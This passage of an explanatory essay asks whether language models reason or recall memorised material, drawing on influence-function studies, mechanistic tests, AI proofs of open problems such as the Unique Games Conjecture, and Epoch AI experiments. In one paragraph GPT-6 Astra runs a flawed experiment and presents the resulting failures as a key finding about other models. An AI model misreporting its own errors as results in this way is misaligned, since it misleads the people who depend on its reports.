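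Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The factual questions were about things like the height of the tallest mountain. The mathematical ones included finding the slope of a line through two points, such as (1, 2) and (4, 11), where the slope is (11 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 3.

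The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere among the 5 million training documents, so the models didn't seem to draw on it.

For most of the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Different factual questions relied on mostly separate documents. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. If the model had pieced its mathematical answers together from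 a few memorised solutions, it should have depended heavily on the few documents that contained them.

The findings of Ruis and colleagues are good evidence against recall of the exact item, but weaker evidence against reliance on a template, because a page that calculates a slope with different numbers contains both the procedure and a template. They note that their findings apply only to procedures within a single mathematical task. They also chose tasks on which the models got at least 80% right, so the results may not apply to harder problems, where a model might rely on memory.

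The documents were a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from a much larger training set, so a page with the exact solution could have been outside the sample. The method also involves many approximations. Ruis and colleagues checked it by deleting influential documents from a smaller training set and retraining a model. Accuracy fell more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random, so the method seems to find documents that affect accuracy.

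*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) measures memorisation in models' written reasoning. On common versions of its tasks, correct answers had a slightly higher average memorisation score than wrong ones, 0.392 against 0.356. On rare versions, correct answers had the lower score, 0.443 against 0.468. Memorisation may therefore help with familiar problems but cause errors on unfamiliar ones. The differences are small, though, and a model might also fall back on memorised phrases because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

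### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for a general procedure in the network itself. The clearest cases are the small networks mentioned earlier that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. One way to calculate this without a table of sums is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The total is 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock.

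Networks trained on clock arithmetic can learn a method much like this, using several circles at once. The method works for any pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data. If a researcher has correctly identified the parts of the network that carry out the method, deleting them should ruin its answers to new sums, while deleting the parts that store memorised sums should leave those answers intact. Unlike an accuracy score, this test can distinguish recall from calculation when both give the right answer.

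These networks are tiny, however, and each learns a single task for which researchers can list every possible question. A large language model has many ways to reach an answer, so finding that it uses a general method for one kind of sum doesn't show that it uses the same method for a word problem.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the knights-and-knaves puzzles and then examined it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They tested the probes at each layer and on puzzles with different numbers of people, and they counted the results as part of their evidence that the model had learned to reason. The probe results add to the evidence from higher scores on new puzzles, but they are weaker evidence than a deletion test because a probe can show that information is present in a network without showing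 that the network uses it. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to alter the information and see whether the model's answer changed to match.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knows. AI systems have recently solved several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in the autumn of 2026.

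The conjecture concerns a colouring problem in which each point in a network needs one of a fixed set of colours. Every link between two points has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with a colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every link, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one point determines the colours of all the points connected to it. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that if a few links may fail, it is extremely hard to tell networks in which some colouring satisfies almost every link from networks in which no colouring satisfies more than a few. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) puts it in general terms, such problems can be very hard to approximate even poorly.

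Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together, and that it comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson after a first reading that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Here, a code is a longer way of writing information that lets a checker detect errors by reading only a small part of it. She said the new code was neither of two codes familiar in the field.

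The proof can't have come from recalling a known answer. It is also unlikely to be a known proof with the details changed, because its central construction was new to an expert who knew the earlier attempts. This makes it much stronger evidence of competence than a high score on a benchmark whose answers someone might have posted.

The methods may still have been familiar. Moshkovitz recognised the construction as a code with a test for errors, which is a known type, though this example was new. She also said that the paper refers to much earlier work, often confusingly, and researchers had published on the conjecture for years. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Training on the earlier literature would have exposed a model to many of the ideas that people had tried.

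The same applies to an earlier success in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. An earlier article in Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area. Familiar ideas can lead to a new result if the model applies them where nobody had used them before. Much of human mathematics also progresses this way, and choosing the right idea and making it work in a new setting is a large part of mathematical competence.

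Solving an open problem is good evidence of competence only the first time. Now that the proof is public, later models can train on it, so proving the conjecture again will be weak evidence of competence because the model may have memorized the proof.

### When the answer reaches the training data

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, whose method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

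Fable 5 found no improvement. Sol achieved at most 35% of the paper's gain, or 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded gains that didn't come from the method. It seems to have copied earlier methods. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the paper, did better than either. It searched the starting code for the name of the paper's method, and Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorisation. The task tested whether the older models could invent a method, but it mainly tested whether Astra could carry out an idea it already knew. Knowing the idea wasn't enough for Astra to match the original result.

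The experiment used only one paper, which the researchers chose because its method had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either, so the models' failure doesn't show that they can't invent anything.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work in November 2026. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

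Poor judgement can spoil work that needs no new ideas. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an example in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In the study's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Across the study, models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

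### How a model can prove a theorem and fail a riddle

These results don't contradict the mathematical breakthroughs, because extra attempts help more with a formal proof than with a research report. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof, so an AI system can keep trying until it finds one that works. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99.3%. Yet a model that solved only 1% of a benchmark's problems at the first attempt would look incompetent. With a research report, no program can check whether a model has misjudged which finding matters most.

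The published theorems are also successes chosen from an unknown number of attempts. They show that a system can solve some very hard problems, but not how often it fails on equally hard ones. Benchmarks and tests with variants measure how often a model is right, and even the best models sometimes fail easy questions when they have to answer every version correctly to get credit.

Altered problems, unlike open ones, also test whether a solver notices that a familiar answer no longer applies. In the puzzle about the two cars, the familiar answer is easy to recall, and only one changed detail shows that it is wrong. An open problem has no usual answer to repeat. Familiar methods can still mislead a solver, but the proof won't pass the checker until the solver finds a method that works. A model could therefore have enough mathematical skill to prove a new theorem and still tell a user that two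 cars driving apart will meet in 2.3 hours.
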